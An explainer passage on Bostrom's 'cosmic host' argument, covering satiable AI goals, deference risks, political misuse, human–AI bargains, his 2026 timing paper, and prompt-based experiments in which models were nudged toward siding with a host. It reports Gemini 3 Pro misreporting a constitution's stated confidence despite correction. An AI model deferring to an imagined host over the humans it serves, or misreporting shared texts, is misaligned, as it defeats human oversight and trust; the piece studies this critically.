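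An AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible would value the two offers equally, and would take the gamble if the second offer rose to 101 galaxies. It would be a dangerous neighbour, because it might start a war that it had a 99% chance of losing. A satiable AI would have little to gain from such a war and could make peace without giving up much.

Some human values are insatiable. In his 2014 paper, Bostrom notes that for a utilitarian who counts happy minds, one more is worth the same whether there are already 10 or 10 billion. An AI aligned with a committed utilitarian could try to acquire as many galaxies as the paper-clip maker would.

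Whether a host would want humans to solve alignment depends on what kinds of AI we would build if we failed. If failures tend to produce resource-hungry AIs with different, competing goals, Bostrom thinks the host may prefer an AI aligned with humans, because human values are easier to satisfy. But if nearly all failures produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may prefer that we fail, since our AI would then share its goal. For example, a host made up of AIs that want to make paper clips would gain more from another such AI than from one that loved humans.

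Bostrom adds that giving an AI a satiable goal might be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. That might satisfy a distant host, but it wouldn't be enough to protect humans. An AI content with a single galaxy would not trouble anyone in the rest of the cosmos, but humans could lose everything if that galaxy were the Milky Way.

### Whether deference is safe for humans

A host-aligned AI's deference to the host makes it safe for the host but dangerous for humans. If the AI would shut itself down because it believed the host preferred it not to exist, it might also destroy humanity if it believed the host preferred that. An AI that put humans first would refuse to turn the Earth into computers for the benefit of strangers, but a fully deferential AI would refuse only if it thought the host would object.

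Bostrom answers that good citizens keep something for themselves. That would protect humans if cosmic norms entitled newcomers to a fair share, but he doesn't show that they do. He also recommends a cooperative AI, which need not obey the host in everything. Designers could require it to protect humans first and respect cosmic norms only where the two don't conflict. This would make humans safer, but it comes close to insisting on our own norms, which he warns against.

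As a compromise, the commentator who set out the assumption ladder suggests that an AI give cosmic norms a small weight at first and increase it as evidence makes it clearer that they exist and what they require. This plan is weak because the AI would probably judge the evidence itself. If it became much more intelligent than us, we couldn't tell whether it had discovered something about the host or made a mistake.

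### Who would speak for the host

People disagree about how fast to develop AI, whose values it should serve and who should control it. These are political questions, and someone who appeals to the host can make them look like questions of cosmic law. Kings who claimed to rule by divine right had a similar advantage, because their subjects had no way to check the claim.

The timing argument shows how this could happen. Bostrom writes that the delays most likely to stop superintelligence for good include public stigma against AI and institutions able to monitor and police its development worldwide. A company that wanted less regulation could cite this to claim the host was on its side. Its opponents could reply that the host would hate a quarrelsome AI and would want more regulation. Neither could prove the other wrong, and the people affected by the decision would have no more say than before.

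Bostrom does not claim to speak for the host, and he hedges his conclusions about timing. It would be unfair to dismiss an argument because somebody might misuse it, and people already appeal to many unverifiable political ideals. But an official who appeals to public welfare can at least hear from the public. When a proposal rests only on what a host might want, it is safer to ask whether the proposal would still be a good idea if there were no host.

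### A bargain between humans and their AI

Humans might hope to get something in return for building an AI that respects cosmic norms. The same commentator tentatively imagines a bargain in which the AI spares humans and leaves them a tiny share of the resources it controls. The AI would give up very little, and humans have some leverage because the region may never follow cosmic norms unless humans build such an AI.

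Humans would have to keep their side of the bargain first, so once the AI existed, it would already have what they had to offer, and Soares's objection to relying on such bargains would apply. The commentator accepts that the bargain holds only if the AI treats its own conduct towards its makers as evidence of how similar AIs elsewhere treat theirs, is still uncertain enough for that evidence to matter, and cares about what happens in distant places.

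People could try to make a deal earlier, with AIs that are not yet powerful enough to ignore them, while humans still have something to offer or withhold. But a weaker AI may be unable to bind the stronger ones that replace it, especially if they have different goals.

The commentator also discusses a promise in the other direction. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a new constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. One interpretation is that Anthropic is publicly committing to treat Claude fairly, in the hope that Claude will respond in kind. The constitution doesn't mention decision theory, and nobody knows whether Claude reasons about it this way.

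### A separate argument about people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of timing without relying on a cosmic host. He asked only what would be best for people already alive, and set aside "arcane" considerations, including simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences. He still called them relevant and important, and cited his 2024 draft.

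In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it carried a probability x of killing everyone immediately, people would expect to live longer with it than without it when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The figure is the break-even point for average life expectancy, not a level of risk that Bostrom recommends accepting. In his more detailed models, developers can wait while safety improves, and the best delay is usually no more than a few years. For many settings, he advises moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This resembles the voluntary pause in the 2024 draft. He again warns that badly implemented pauses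 could do more harm than good.

The two arguments are otherwise independent, so someone could reject either and keep the other. People can want to live to be 1,400 without believing in a host, and a host might not care how long they live. Haggstrom, for example, objects that the 2026 paper is a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, but his objection has nothing to do with the host. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that other important factors would have to be weighed before deciding which timeline was best overall.

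Bostrom gave no sign in two 2026 interviews that he had revised his view of the host. In remarks to *Wired* that Futurism reported, he called himself a "fretful optimist" and defended the argument about people now alive. When Raskin asked him about God and the afterlife in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he said people could seriously entertain the idea of an afterlife, partly because simulators might provide one, but he didn't mention the cosmic host. He also said current difficulties with alignment were an "unfortunate vindication" of his earlier warnings.

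### Experiments with language models

Early in 2026, the commentator behind the assumption ladder tested whether current AI models could be persuaded to side with a cosmic host. The test started with 37 principles based on an early constitution for Claude. Language models playing six delegates, including a Kantian, a utilitarian, a Buddhist and a believer in acausal coordination, proposed changes to each principle. Another model combined the proposals into two constitutions, one for an AI that was 10% confident that a host exists and one for an AI that was 90% confident.

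The tested models then responded to 30 moral scenarios, which language models had written from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, a model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and siding with the host. Each model answered both with and without a constitution in its prompt. Most tests were run three times, and a few only once.

The results differed by company:

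- **Gemini 3 Pro**, from Google, sided with the host in 18% of its answers without a constitution and 35% with the 90% version. With the 10% version, its share fell by 15 percentage points from the starting level.
- **Claude Opus 4.5**, from Anthropic, strongly favoured human welfare at first. With the 90% constitution, it chose human welfare 18 points less often, but nearly all of the change went to reducing suffering (up 15 points) and very little to the host (up 4).
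- **GPT-5.1**, from OpenAI, mostly chose to reduce suffering, and sided with the host less often with the 90% constitution than without one.

The fall for GPT-5.1 seems strange, since believing in a host should not make an AI less willing to side with it. It probably happened because the 90% constitution also instructed models to put preventing severe suffering first. In one scenario, keeping a machine running meant intense suffering for trillions of simulated beings. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, sided with the host without a constitution but switched to preventing suffering with this one.

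Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and told models to choose as if setting a policy for many similar agents. Under it, Gemini 3 Pro sided with the host 25 points more often than with no constitution, a bigger rise than the 90% version produced. The model may have been responding to the decision theory and not just to talk of aliens. But the new constitution also omitted the rule about suffering, which could explain the difference. As the experimenter suggests, a better test would give the model a constitution of the same length with its reasoning scrambled.

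The samples are so small that a rise of 17 points amounts to Gemini 3 Pro changing its answer in about five of 30 scenarios. The pattern also changed between versions. The rise with the 90% constitution was only 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and 3 points for Claude Opus 4.6. All three companies have since released newer models, so the results don't describe the systems people use now.

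The experimenter also had two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debate the host, and the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to Bostrom's idea had essentially given in by about the 24th turn. Opus 4.1 also called the idea a flight from politics. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out that a deferential AI would be vulnerable to anyone who could impersonate the host. In both runs of a panel discussion using the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that the document expressed about 90% confidence, even though the other two models corrected it by quoting the text. If an AI can misreport a document that everyone in the discussion can read, people would need very good reasons to trust its account of the host, because they couldn't consult the host to check it.

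The experiments show that a few pages of instructions can change how some models answer questions of this kind. They can't show what a superintelligence would do, since it might reason very differently, and its makers would probably train its values into it instead of adding them to a prompt. The experiments also aren't evidence about the host, because language models helped to write the constitutions, the scenarios and the answers that counted as siding with the host. A model that chose those answers was matching an account of what a host would want that another model had helped to write.
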